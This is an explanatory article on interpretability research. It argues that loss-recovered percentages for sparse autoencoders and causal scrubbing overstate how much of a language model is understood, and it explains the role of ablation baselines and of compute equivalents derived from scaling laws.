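# Why percentage-of-loss-recovered figures overstate how much of a language model is understood

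## What does a loss-recovered percentage measure?

Interpretability researchers try to work out how neural networks arrive at their outputs. A researcher might study one part of a language model and form an account of what that part does. A common way to check the account is a replacement test, in which the researcher swaps the part for something based on the account and measures how well the model still predicts text. Removing the part without a useful substitute makes the predictions worse. Loss recovered is the percentage of that damage which the replacement avoids.

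Scores above 90% are common. The formula alone does not show that a score of 98% means researchers understand 98% of the part, or even of the model, though it is easy to read the score that way.

### Loss, activations and substitutes

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a 2022 post by the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, uses the example of the name "Dursley", which consists of three tokens, " D", "urs" and "ley". If a passage has already mentioned Mr. Dursley and breaks off at "Mrs. Durs", a good prediction for the next token is "ley".

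Loss, short for cross-entropy loss, is the average over many tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gives the right token a probability of 1 has a loss of zero on that token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats with natural logarithms, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms, so 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 nats, or 15.6 bits. When loss rises by 0.1 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the right tokens falls by about a tenth.

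A language model turns text into probabilities by computing long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately. Both blocks add their output to a running total called the residual stream. In a replacement test, the researcher replaces the activations at one place in the model, called the site, with a substitute. The site could be, for example, the residual stream after one layer or the output of one MLP.

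In most of the work that reports loss recovered, the substitute comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers build SAEs because single neurons rarely have a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE is a second, smaller network that re-expresses the activations using a large dictionary of features. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then multiplies each active feature's strength by a fixed direction and adds the results to produce an approximate copy of the original vector. Researchers hope that the features, unlike most neurons, have readable meanings, and some do. For example, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens in *Towards Monosemanticity*,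 but 81% of the tokens on which one of the features is active.

The copy is never exact. The standard training objective penalises the squared distance between the vector and its copy, as well as the total strength of the features. It contains no term for the language model's predictions, so researchers usually use loss recovered to test whether what the copy leaves out mattered to the model.

The test also needs a baseline, which normally comes from ablation. Ablation replaces an activation with something uninformative. Zero ablation sets the activation to zeros. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Resampling ablation sets it to its value on another input, chosen at random.

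### Three runs and a formula

The measurement takes three passes over the same text, which Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, list in order:

1. Run the intact model and record its loss, L_orig.
2. Run it again with the substitute in place at the site, and record L_sub.
3. Run it a third time with the baseline at the same site (zeros, in their case), and record L_base.

The score is then

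loss recovered = 1 − (L_sub − L_orig) / (L_base − L_orig)

The fraction divides the excess loss, which is how much the substitute raises the model's loss, by the baseline damage, which is how much the baseline raises it. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 nats, zeroing the site raises it to 8.0, and using the substitute instead raises it to 3.1. The excess loss is 0.1 nats, the baseline damage is 5 nats, and the score is 1 − 0.1/5, or 98%.

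Some papers write the formula as (L_base − L_sub) / (L_base − L_orig). This is the same quantity, because subtracting the excess loss from the baseline damage leaves L_base − L_sub.

A score of 0% means that the substitute is as bad as the baseline (L_sub = L_base). A score of 100% means that the substitute leaves the average loss unchanged (L_sub = L_orig). It may still behave differently from the part it replaced, because a higher loss on some tokens can cancel a lower loss on others. The score can also fall outside this range. A substitute that does more harm than the baseline scores below 0%, and one that improves the model's predictions scores above 100%.

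In the Redwood post on induction heads, the intact model's loss was 0.160 on the tokens that Redwood selected. Resampling the outputs of two attention heads raised it to 0.213, so the scale from 0% to 100% spanned a loss difference of 0.053. An account of the heads that recovered 35% therefore left the loss at about 0.194. An excess loss of 0.1, which scored 98% in the invented example, would score roughly −89% on this scale. The percentage expresses one increase in loss relative to another, so a reader who does not know L_base cannot convert it back to a loss.

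### How the figure came into use

Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing, the method behind that post, to answer a question that applies to all work of this kind: "how well does this interpretation explain the phenomenon being studied?" (*Causal Scrubbing*, 2022). The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about which information each part of the model carries. If the hypothesis is right, certain activations can be replaced with the model's own activations from a different input without changing its behaviour, because they carry either nothing relevant or the same relevant information. The algorithm makes these swaps at random, as extensively as the hypothesis permits, and measures the loss.

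Redwood's experiment on induction heads was one of the earliest uses of the metric, which Redwood invented. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it, which is how a model can complete "Mrs. Durs". The textbook account consists of three claims, about what such a head searches with, what it matches against and what it copies. Tested one at a time, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss. Tested together they recovered 35%, close to the product of the three figures, and Redwood concluded that the textbook account was "quite incorrect" for this model. After several refinements, a broader hypothesis recovered 91%, but it left several heads in the first layer running as normal and so explained little of what they did. Redwood was still dissatisfied, and the post ends with a more specific hypothesis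 that explained more but recovered five points less, at 86%.

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* formally defines the percentage of loss recovered using a different baseline from the induction experiment. This baseline shuffles the pairing between the model's outputs and the correct answers, which corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's inputs and outputs are unrelated. The appendix then warns that the resulting percentage "is not very meaningful as a fraction" and describes it as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses. Redwood did claim that a hypothesis nearer to 100% yields predictions more consistent with the model's. This ordering helps in choosing between two hypotheses tested in the same way, but it gives no meaning to the distance between 90% and 100%.

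Anthropic applied the measurement to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) the following year. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. An SAE with 4,096 features recovered 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP provides, meaning that replacing the activations with the SAE's output raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing them did. An SAE with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%. Both figures cover only the MLP, not the attention block or the model's other components.

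Bricken and colleagues report these numbers under the heading "How much of the model does our interpretation explain?" and refer to the fraction of loss "explained". This wording encourages the stronger reading, but they do not endorse it. They say the question in the heading is the one they are least able to answer, and they advise taking the numbers with "a significant grain of salt". Their main worry is that they expect each further gain in the explained fraction to need more and more features. They also doubt that all their features have a single clear meaning. They do claim that the 79% measures "something real", based on separate experiments in which suppressing or forcing an individual feature changed the model's output in the way its interpretation predicted.

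By 2024 the figure had become a standard axis for comparing SAE designs. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) took the metric from Bricken and colleagues, defined it as above, with zero ablation as the baseline, and plotted it against the average number of features active at once. Their models ranged from a one-layer network to Gemma-7B, and their sites included MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. They concluded from the plots that, at any given sparsity, their new design reconstructed activations more faithfully than the old one. To test whether people could make sense of the features, they used human ratings instead of loss recovered. The raters judged features without knowing which design had produced them, and the two designs came out about equally interpretable.

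*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that makes the same separation. It scores more than 200 SAEs on eight metrics and classes loss recovered as a measure of reconstruction, separate from interpretability, concept detection and feature disentanglement. It calculates loss recovered with the second formula above, again using zero ablation. The paper calls the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE, and adds that small gains on it need not lead to better representations or better results on practical tasks.

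Later users have not always kept to such limits. Xu and colleagues, who trained SAEs on the eighth layer of GPT-2, treat loss recovered as a measure of faithfulness to the original model, and say a higher score shows that the SAE has captured the features most salient to the model's predictions. That claim goes beyond the metric, which measures how far the average loss moved but does not show which features kept it from moving further. However, they also report a separate interpretability score, and none of the works in this line equates the percentage of loss recovered with a percentage understood.

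### From "98% recovered" to "98% understood"

A reader who makes that equation has to supply four assumptions.

A loss-recovered percentage measures the share of a model that is understood only if 0% means that nothing is understood. In practice, 0% is the loss of a model with a broken part or scrambled answers. Redwood notes in an appendix that its shuffled baseline does worse than a calibrated guess made with no information about the input, so such a guess would score above 0%. Other baselines put the zero point elsewhere.

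The equation also requires loss to be proportional to capability, with each nat corresponding to the same amount of ability anywhere on the scale. Otherwise, a 2% shortfall in the loss need not correspond to 2% of what the model can do. The long tail that Bricken and colleagues expect is a reason to doubt this proportionality, since the last few percent may contain many features that each matter rarely. One way to measure such a shortfall is to estimate how much less computation would be enough to train a model with that higher loss.

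The score also depends on the average loss across tokens, so very different errors can produce the same result. An excess loss of 0.1 nats per token could mean 0.1 nats on every token, or 10 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the rest. Given the same baseline, the score is 98% in both cases, even though in the second the substitute has destroyed whatever the model was doing on those tokens. Redwood reasonably preferred the average loss to a comparison of the full range of outputs, because matching every output would require researchers to explain the model's noise as well as its behaviour. As a result, the score cannot show whether the substitute has lost one of the model's skills or only some of its noise.

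Finally, the reader must assume that if a substitute predicts well, someone understands it. The formula uses only three losses, which don't show what the substitute is or whether anyone can follow it. Redwood acknowledges in its appendix that a hypothesis could replace a function in the model with a lookup table of its inputs and outputs, and that causal scrubbing doesn't rule this out because it is meant to check whether an interpretation is faithful. An SAE that reconstructs every activation perfectly would recover 100% of the loss, but Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could in theory do this without giving any meaningful insight into the model.

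## How does the choice of baseline move the score?

The formula divides the excess loss by the baseline damage, which depends on the baseline the researcher chooses. A baseline that breaks the model badly pushes every score towards 100%. Zero ablation, the usual choice in work on SAEs, can do so much damage that almost any working substitute scores well.

### Zeroing the residual stream

The residual stream holds everything the earlier layers have passed on about the text, including the token at each position. Setting it to zeros partway through the model erases this information. The later layers still run, but they never received such an input in training, so they have not learned to respond to it with a cautious prediction.

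Zero ablation can give a higher loss than a uniform guess, which gives 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses for Gemma-7B, a Google model whose intact loss on their text is 2.54 nats. Its vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a uniform guess would give a loss of 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream after the last layer gives the same loss, because every token then gets the same score. Zeroing it earlier raises the loss further, to 16.2 nats after layer 6, 30.4 after layer 13 and 19.6 after layer 20. These losses are higher than that of a uniform guess because the ablated model strongly favors wrong tokens. At 30.4 nats, it typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 15 trillion.

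Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2 nats and the substitute raises it to 3. The table shows how the score for this one result changes across five baselines. All the losses are made up for illustration, including the 7 and 5 nats assumed for the two guesses from word statistics.

| Baseline (illustrative) | L_base | Baseline damage | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of the residual stream | 13 | 11 | 91% |
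| Uniform guess over 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 8.8 | 89% |
| Guess from how common each word is | 7 | 5 | 80% |
| Guess from the previous word alone | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| A small language model | 3 | 1 | 0% |

The excess loss is 1 nat in every row, so the typical probability of the right token has fallen to 37% of what it was. Converting a score from one baseline to another means multiplying its shortfall from 100% by the old baseline damage and dividing by the new. The 9.1% shortfall in the first row becomes 9.1 × 11/5, or 20%, in the third.

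Replacing the residual stream with a constant vector cannot produce a stricter baseline than the one in the third row. If the same vector is used at every position, the model's output no longer depends on the text (leaving aside small effects of position), so the best the model can do is give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency.

Some scores with similar names use no ablation. A 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, divides the excess loss by L_orig, so a score of 0% means the loss has doubled. The invented substitute would score 50% on this scale. The log warns against comparing its figures with those in other papers without converting them.

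### Ninety percent at different sites

A score of 90% means that the excess loss is a tenth of the loss that the baseline ablation adds. That is 0.02 nats where ablation adds 0.2 nats, and 1.1 nats where it adds 11. Both cases occur within a single model. The next table lists six SAEs from the Gemma-7B results, some of the older design and some of the new gated design, all with scores close to 90%.

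| Site in Gemma-7B | Damage from zero ablation (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 20 | 0.030 | 0.003 | 89.5% |
| MLP output, layer 20 | 0.146 | 0.014 | 90.3% |
| MLP output, layer 6 | 0.234 | 0.022 | 90.7% |
| Residual stream, layer 27 | 9.9 | 0.97 | 90.3% |
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 13.6 | 1.19 | 91.2% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 23.6 | 2.16 | 90.8% |

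The last SAE raises the model's loss about 700 times as much as the first, yet scores slightly better. Across sites, the SAE with the higher score can even be the one that raises the loss more. One gated SAE on the residual stream at layer 13 scores 98.3% and raises the loss by 0.47 nats, while another on the attention output of the same layer scores 46% and raises it by 0.008 nats.

Dividing by the damage from zero ablation makes sense if that damage measures how much a part of the model contributes. Some parts do more than others, and a substitute that loses a tenth of a minor part's contribution has arguably done its job as well as one that loses a tenth of a major part's. But at the last MLP, zero ablation plainly doesn't measure contribution. Zeroing that MLP's output gives a loss of 26.1 nats, more than twice the 12.45 nats of a uniform guess. Missing information can't account for the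 loss above 12.45 nats. That excess comes from what the zeros do to the model, but it still enlarges the divisor.

### The bracket checker

In one of Redwood's own experiments, the baseline hid a result that was worse than guessing. Redwood tried out causal scrubbing on a task with a known solution, using a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two attention heads each. The string `())()`, for example, is unbalanced.

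A string of brackets is balanced if it has as many opening as closing brackets and if, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Redwood hypothesized that the model runs approximately these two tests. Under this hypothesis, a head in the first layer computes, for each position, the proportion of brackets from there to the end that are opening ones. The MLPs of the first two layers turn these proportions into yes-or-no answers. Two later heads then pass on the result of the first test, together with a check that the string begins with an opening bracket, and a third head passes on the result of the second test.

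The intact model was almost perfect on randomly generated strings, with a loss of 0.0003 nats. Redwood's baseline with shuffled answers had a loss of 4.30 nats and an accuracy of 61%. The loss is so high because the model puts almost all its probability on one answer, even when that answer is wrong. Dividing 4.30 nats by the 39% of answers that were wrong gives about 11 nats per mistake, or a probability of roughly 1 in 60,000 for the right answer.

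A constant guess does far better. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that never looks at the brackets, and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26%, has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573 nats.

The constant guess would score 87% on Redwood's scale. The table below takes its losses and first column of scores from *Causal scrubbing* and adds each score recalculated with the constant guess set to 0%.

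| Hypothesis | Loss (nats) | Score, shuffled baseline | Score, constant-guess baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads report the count, one reports the other test | 0.52 | 88% | 9% |
| As above, with the check on the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| Adds how the two count heads get their input | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| Adds instead how the third head gets its input | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| Combines both additions | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

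The final hypothesis, the most specific of the five, left the model with more than twice the loss of a constant guess. Redwood's researchers have sometimes given its score as 80%, but the score calculated from the table is 72% (1 − 1.22/4.30). Even a score of 80% would mean a loss of 0.86, which is still worse than the constant guess.

Redwood has accepted that the table should have included the constant guess, but defends the result as meaningful. Causal scrubbing swaps in real activations from other strings, so the scrubbed model still makes confident predictions where it has lost the information that justified them. Each wrong prediction then adds a lot to the loss. Redwood's researchers expect that a simple recalibration, rescaling and shifting the model's log-probabilities to fit the data, would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess, but they have not reported trying it.

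The accuracies partly support this. The scrubbed model classified 82% of the strings correctly, whereas answering "unbalanced" every time would get 74%, so its outputs carry some information about the brackets. But 82% is only about a third of the way from 74% to a perfect score, and "72% of the loss recovered" sounds much better than that. Readers can fairly ask for a good deal more argument before taking a loss worse than a constant prediction's as evidence of understanding. In a comment on *Causal scrubbing* some months after its publication, one of the researchers said their biggest regret was that "I thought I knew how to interpret the numbers".

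### Zeros, averages and other inputs

Instead of zeros, the baseline can be the average activation (mean ablation) or an activation from another input (resampling ablation). Redwood prefers resampling ablation and gives three objections to zero and mean ablation in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*.

Replacing activations with zero or with their average can put the model in a state that no real input produces. Zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and the average may not be realistic either. If the real activations form a ring, for instance, their average lies in the empty middle. A resampled activation is at least one that the model has produced.

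Redwood's second objection is that mean ablation can have an arbitrary effect on the loss. Suppose a model estimates some quantity, and its estimates happen to be larger whenever a certain part is set to its average value, although the part has no bearing on the task. Mean ablation makes the part look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, because the predictions get worse, and harmful on data where it guesses too low, because they improve.

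Zero and mean ablation also remove variation that the model may depend on. Redwood imagines a model trained with modules randomly switched off. It normally uses two modules, but has learned to fall back on a third when the second is off. Zeroing the second module activates the fallback, so performance barely changes and the module seems not to matter. If the researcher instead replaces the module's output with its output on another input, the model keeps relying on it and performs much worse.

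This last objection concerns tests of the claim that a part is unimportant. In those tests, a harsh ablation is a safeguard because it raises the loss under a wrong hypothesis and so lowers the score. But when resampling sets the baseline, more damage increases the divisor and raises every score. Redwood's reasons for preferring resampling in the experiment therefore do not support using it as the zero point of the scale.

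### Taking only the information away

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing an activation can hurt a model's performance. The replacement deletes information about the input that later layers would have used. It can also insert misleading information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the text as if it were a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training and produce nonsense.

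Zeros, averages and resampled activations all remove all the information the site carried about the input, because none of them depends on it. If one does more damage than another, the difference must come from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore look for the constant that does the least damage, starting from the average activation and adjusting it by gradient descent to reduce the loss. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because a random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from the individual values, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member.

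The test used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, replacing the component's output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zeros, 17.7% as much as a resampled activation and 33.0% as much as the average. By this measure, about nine tenths of the damage from zeroing the median component was spoofing, and resampling was a harsher baseline than the mean.

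If the ratio for zeros held at a site where an SAE scores 98%, it would score 82% against the best constant, and an SAE that scores 90% would drop to 10%. These conversions are only illustrations, because Li and Janson measured single components on one narrow task and measured damage against the intact model's predictions instead of the true next token.

The Gemma-7B results suggest the same for SAEs on ordinary text. An SAE with almost no active features replaces the activations with a nearly constant vector, which carries almost no information about the text. One SAE on the MLP output at layer 6 averages 0.2 active features per token and still scores 42%. Another, on the attention output at layer 27, has an average that rounds to 0.0 and scores 121%, above the 100% that a perfect reconstruction would score. It lowers the model's loss from 2.54 to 2.43 nats, whereas replacing the output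 with zeros raises it to 3.08.

Zero ablation also doesn't inflate the damage by the same factor for every component. Li and Janson also measured the damage from a more selective method, which replaces each component's activation with its activation on the same prompt with different names. This leaves most of the context intact and removes mainly the information that the task requires. They then ranked the components by damage under each method. The correlation with the selective method's ranking was 0.91 for the best constant, about 0.83 for both averages and resampled activations, and 0.59 for zeros. Someone who divides by zero-ablation damage to put different parts of a model on a common scale is therefore using a fairly unreliable measure of how much each part matters.

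The same problem arises in work on circuits, which are small sets of components that together perform a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compares zero and mean ablation for finding the components needed for a task. With zero ablation, the extracted circuit needed more components to perform well. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can disturb later ones that matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation for its main experiments, but describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model and repeats the experiments with mean ablation as a check.

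### The defence from rankings

Zero ablation is still common for SAEs. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the residual stream with zeros for its baseline, and *Aligned Training* (2026), which follows the SAEBench protocol, also zeroes the activations. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead uses the average over each batch of text, and gives two reasons. The first is that zeros can destabilise rotary position embeddings, which many models use to encode word order. This reason is unclear, because rotary embeddings work by rotating vectors and a rotated zero vector is still zero. The second is that zeros push the model so far from its usual inputs that the ablation looks more damaging than it should, which is much the same as Redwood's first objection.

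The researchers who introduced gated SAEs also have a low opinion of zero ablation, and have said they kept it mainly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work and partly because it is easier to explain. Mean ablation requires choosing what to average over, and later papers have chosen differently. *Feature Starvation* averages over a batch of ordinary text, while *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* averages over altered versions of the task's prompts. Two scores measured against mean ablation may therefore also have different zero points.

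The main defence of the paper's baseline is that the choice makes no difference to the comparison. The two SAE designs were tested at the same site in the same model, so they share L_orig and L_base, and changing the baseline stretches or compresses the scale without altering the order. This is algebraically correct, and the ratio between the two designs' shortfalls from 100% also stays the same. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B's residual stream, a gated SAE with about 29 active features scores 98.6%, and an SAE of the older design with about 28 scores 97.2%. If the baseline loss were 7 nats instead of 19.6, the scores would be 94.7% and 89.1%. With either baseline, the older design increases the loss about twice as much as the gated one, but this is hard to see when the scores differ by only 1.4 points.

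Changing the baseline preserves rankings at one site only if the new baseline is worse than the intact model. At the attention output of layer 27, a nearly constant vector improves on the intact model, so using it as the baseline would make the divisor negative and reverse the ranking. The condition usually holds, and ranking at one site is much of what SAE papers use the figure for. But the choice of baseline can still affect comparisons between sites or models, and whether a single score looks good. Rajamanoharan and colleagues added the underlying losses to a revised version of their paper so that readers could apply another baseline.

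### A small model as the baseline

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between interpretability researchers, one participant argues that an explanation can score very high against mean ablation even if it covers none of what makes a model clever. GPT-2 small already closes most of the gap in loss between that baseline and GPT-4. Even with a better ablation, an explanation that captured only what GPT-2 small can do would score well as an explanation of GPT-4, while leaving out the abilities that people most want to understand.

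A more optimistic participant then suggests reporting what percentage of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 an explanation covers. The sceptic answers that this only rescales the percentage of the gap between simple word frequencies and GPT-4, and doesn't answer the main question of how high the percentage has to be.

The answer is arithmetically correct. With the illustrative losses used earlier, an excess loss of 0.1 nats scores 98% against word frequencies and 90% against the small model. Anyone who required 98% on the first scale should require 90% on the second, because both scores describe the same excess loss.

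Still, the scale affects what readers can learn from the score. Few people know how a language model performs with its residual stream zeroed, but many have used a small model and know roughly what it gets wrong. The sceptic makes a similar comparison, estimating that an explanation of GPT-4 that scores below 98% against word or word-pair frequencies would leave it performing like GPT-3.5. The sceptic said the numbers needed checking, but if this rough estimate is correct, a score of 98% becomes 0% with GPT-3.5 as the baseline.

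Using a small model as the baseline requires choosing which one, and if it divides text into tokens differently from the model being explained, the two models' losses per token are not directly comparable. The choice of text also matters. The optimistic participant points out that the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-4 may be very large on some narrow prompts, so the same explanation could score quite differently there.

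The small model's loss does have one practical advantage as a baseline, since it is the same at every site. If a small model had a loss 1 nat higher than Gemma-7B's on the same text, the SAE on the attention output at layer 20 would score 99.7% against that baseline, compared with 89.5% against zeros. The SAE on the last MLP would score −116%, compared with 90.8% against zeros. Because the divisor is the same at every site, the percentage is just the excess loss in other units, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the excess loss directly, in nats per prediction.

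## How much capability can a shortfall of one or two percent hide?

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports two measurements of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. But with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a language model trained with 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. The paper gives the 10% figure in the main text and the 98.2% in a footnote.

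The SAE learned 16 million features from activations on 40 billion tokens. For each activation, it keeps a fixed number of the features that respond most strongly and sets the rest to zero. It works on the residual stream at one layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. The researchers wanted a layer late enough that it should contain many features, but not so late that it was already specialised for predicting the next token.

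Gao and colleagues expressed the loss in terms of training compute because raw losses are hard to judge in absolute terms and zero ablation inflates the scores. Their two figures are compatible because a language model's loss falls slowly as training compute grows. A model trained with far less compute can therefore still score close to the original on a scale whose other end is the loss of a broken model.

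### How loss depends on compute

Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite text. The published constants are E = 1.69 nats, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The loss above E is called reducible because more compute could still remove it.

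Training compute, C, is roughly 6ND. On a fixed budget, a larger model therefore sees less text. The best split is the one at which moving a little compute from parameters to text, or back, no longer helps. This happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in the same ratio at every compute-optimal size, and they shrink together as compute grows. Putting D = C/(6N) into the equation gives an optimal N that grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the reducible loss then follows

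L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is −0.154. Doubling the compute removes only about 10% of the reducible loss, and multiplying it by ten removes about 30%. A model trained with a tenth of the compute has about 1.42 times as much reducible loss.

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0 nats, of which 0.31 is reducible, and zero ablation raises the loss to 13. The next table lists the scores of substitutes that raise its loss to that of a model trained on less compute.

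| Compute equivalent | L_sub (nats) | Excess loss (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.03 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| One tenth | 2.13 | 0.13 | 98.8% |
| One hundredth | 2.32 | 0.32 | 97.1% |
| One thousandth | 2.59 | 0.59 | 94.7% |
| One ten-thousandth | 2.97 | 0.97 | 91.2% |

The substitute used earlier to compare five baselines, with a loss of 3 nats, has a compute equivalent of about one part in 12,000.

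GPT-4's SAE scored 98.2%, slightly less than the 98.8% in the second row of the table. The losses in the table are invented, and small changes to them would account for the difference. If zero ablation raised GPT-4's loss by 11 nats, as in the example, a score of 98.2% would mean an excess loss of 0.2 nats. Cutting training compute to a tenth would raise the loss by the same amount in a model with a reducible loss of 0.47 nats. OpenAI's researchers also used passages of only 64 tokens, and a model's loss is higher with so little context than on longer documents.

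Other constants give somewhat different results. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed data behind the Chinchilla law from a published chart and refitted the formula. Its constants include E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which give an exponent of −0.178. Cutting compute to a tenth then adds 0.09 nats of loss instead of 0.13, and the score in the second row becomes 99.2%. The change matters more when converting from loss to compute. An excess loss of 0.13 nats corresponds to 10% of the compute with the original constants and about 5% with Epoch AI's.

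### The same excess loss in a stronger model

With the original constants, the conversion from loss to compute is

compute equivalent = ((L_orig − E) / (L_sub − E))^6.5

L_base does not appear in the formula, so the compute equivalent does not depend on the choice of ablation, but it does depend heavily on the model's original loss. An excess loss of 0.1 nats gives a compute equivalent of 62% for a model with a loss of 3.0 nats, 16% for one at 2.0 nats, and 1.5% for one at 1.8 nats. With a baseline loss of 13 nats, the loss-recovered score is about 99% in all three cases.

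A better model has less reducible loss left, so the same 0.1-nat increase in loss undoes a larger share of what its training achieved. If one threshold, such as 99%, is used for successive generations of models, a substitute for a newer model could meet it while giving up a far larger share of the training compute than its predecessor's substitute did.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed SAEs with more features to reach the same reconstruction error, with the number of features active at once held fixed. For GPT-4 itself, adding features reduces the error slowly. With 128 features active at once, their fitted formula predicts an error of 0.23 for an SAE with 16 million features, where 1 is the error from always predicting the average activation. The formula predicts an error of 0.21 with ten times as many features, and the predicted error stays above 0.18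 however many are added.

The earlier Gemma-7B results show how much the two measures can differ. The last column below applies the Chinchilla constants to the model's intact loss of 2.54 nats. It is only a rough guide, because Gemma-7B uses a different tokenizer and Google trained it on far more text than the optimal split calls for.

| SAE in Gemma-7B | Loss recovered | Excess loss (nats) | Rough compute equivalent |
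|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 20 | 89.5% | 0.003 | 98% |
| Residual stream, layer 20, gated design | 98.6% | 0.24 | 20% |
| Residual stream, layer 20, older design | 97.2% | 0.48 | 5% |
| MLP output, layer 27 | 90.8% | 2.16 | 0.03% |

The first and last SAEs have nearly the same score, but the last leaves the model with the same loss as a model trained on a few ten-thousandths of the compute. The two designs in the middle rows differ by 1.4 points, which corresponds to roughly a fourfold difference in compute.

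### Comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-3.5

Several researchers have tried to put the shortfall in terms of models people have used. These comparisons are estimates, and none comes with a published calculation.

Leo Gao, first author on the GPT-4 paper, guessed in an online discussion of the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues that GPT-2 "probably recovers 90% of the loss of GPT-4" against zero ablation, although it obviously explains only a tiny fraction of what GPT-4 can do. The guess is plausible. With the losses in the invented example, a score of 90% corresponds to a loss of 3.1 nats and a compute equivalent of about one part in 19,000.

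Ryan Greenblatt, one of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), made the estimate mentioned earlier that GPT-4 falls to the level of GPT-3.5 when an explanation scores below 98% against a baseline of word or word-pair frequencies. He proposed looking up the explained model's absolute loss on a curve of loss against training compute, because the abilities that matter for safety lie in the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4. Using what he called "napkin math", he concluded that an explanation of a large model needs to recover about 99% of the loss.

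If the intact loss is 2 nats and word frequencies give 7, a shortfall of 2% is 0.1 nats, and the compute equivalent is 16%. Greenblatt's comparison would then hold if GPT-3.5 had about a sixth of GPT-4's compute, counting any improvement in training methods as extra compute. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so outsiders cannot check this. Greenblatt also allowed that an explanation scoring below 98% might include things only GPT-4 can do, but he argued that the score is not enough to tell whether it does.

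One interpretability researcher, extrapolating from Chinchilla curves, guessed that most SAEs leave a model performing like one trained with 1% to 10% of the original compute, or less. The 10% for GPT-4 was the best result this researcher knew of. The guess rests on few cases, because most papers did not give enough information to calculate this figure. It also covers only one SAE at one layer. Tracing a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, and each can make the model's performance worse.

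Few papers have measured compute equivalents since. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports one for a method that splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into many subcomponents. The original model has a loss of 2.71 nats, and the version rebuilt from subcomponents has a loss between 2.72 and 3.02 nats, depending on how the test chooses which subcomponents to mask, or turn down. If zero ablation gave a loss of 13 nats, every result in this range would count as 97% or more of the loss recovered.

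The rebuilt model recovered about 82% of the pretraining compute with no subcomponents masked and without a leftover component that training had made as unimportant as possible. That is far above the 10% for GPT-4, but the two figures are hard to compare because the rebuilt model used all its subcomponents at once, whereas GPT-4's SAE used only a small selection of its features for each token. An explanation that relies on a few subcomponents for each input has to work when the rest are turned down.

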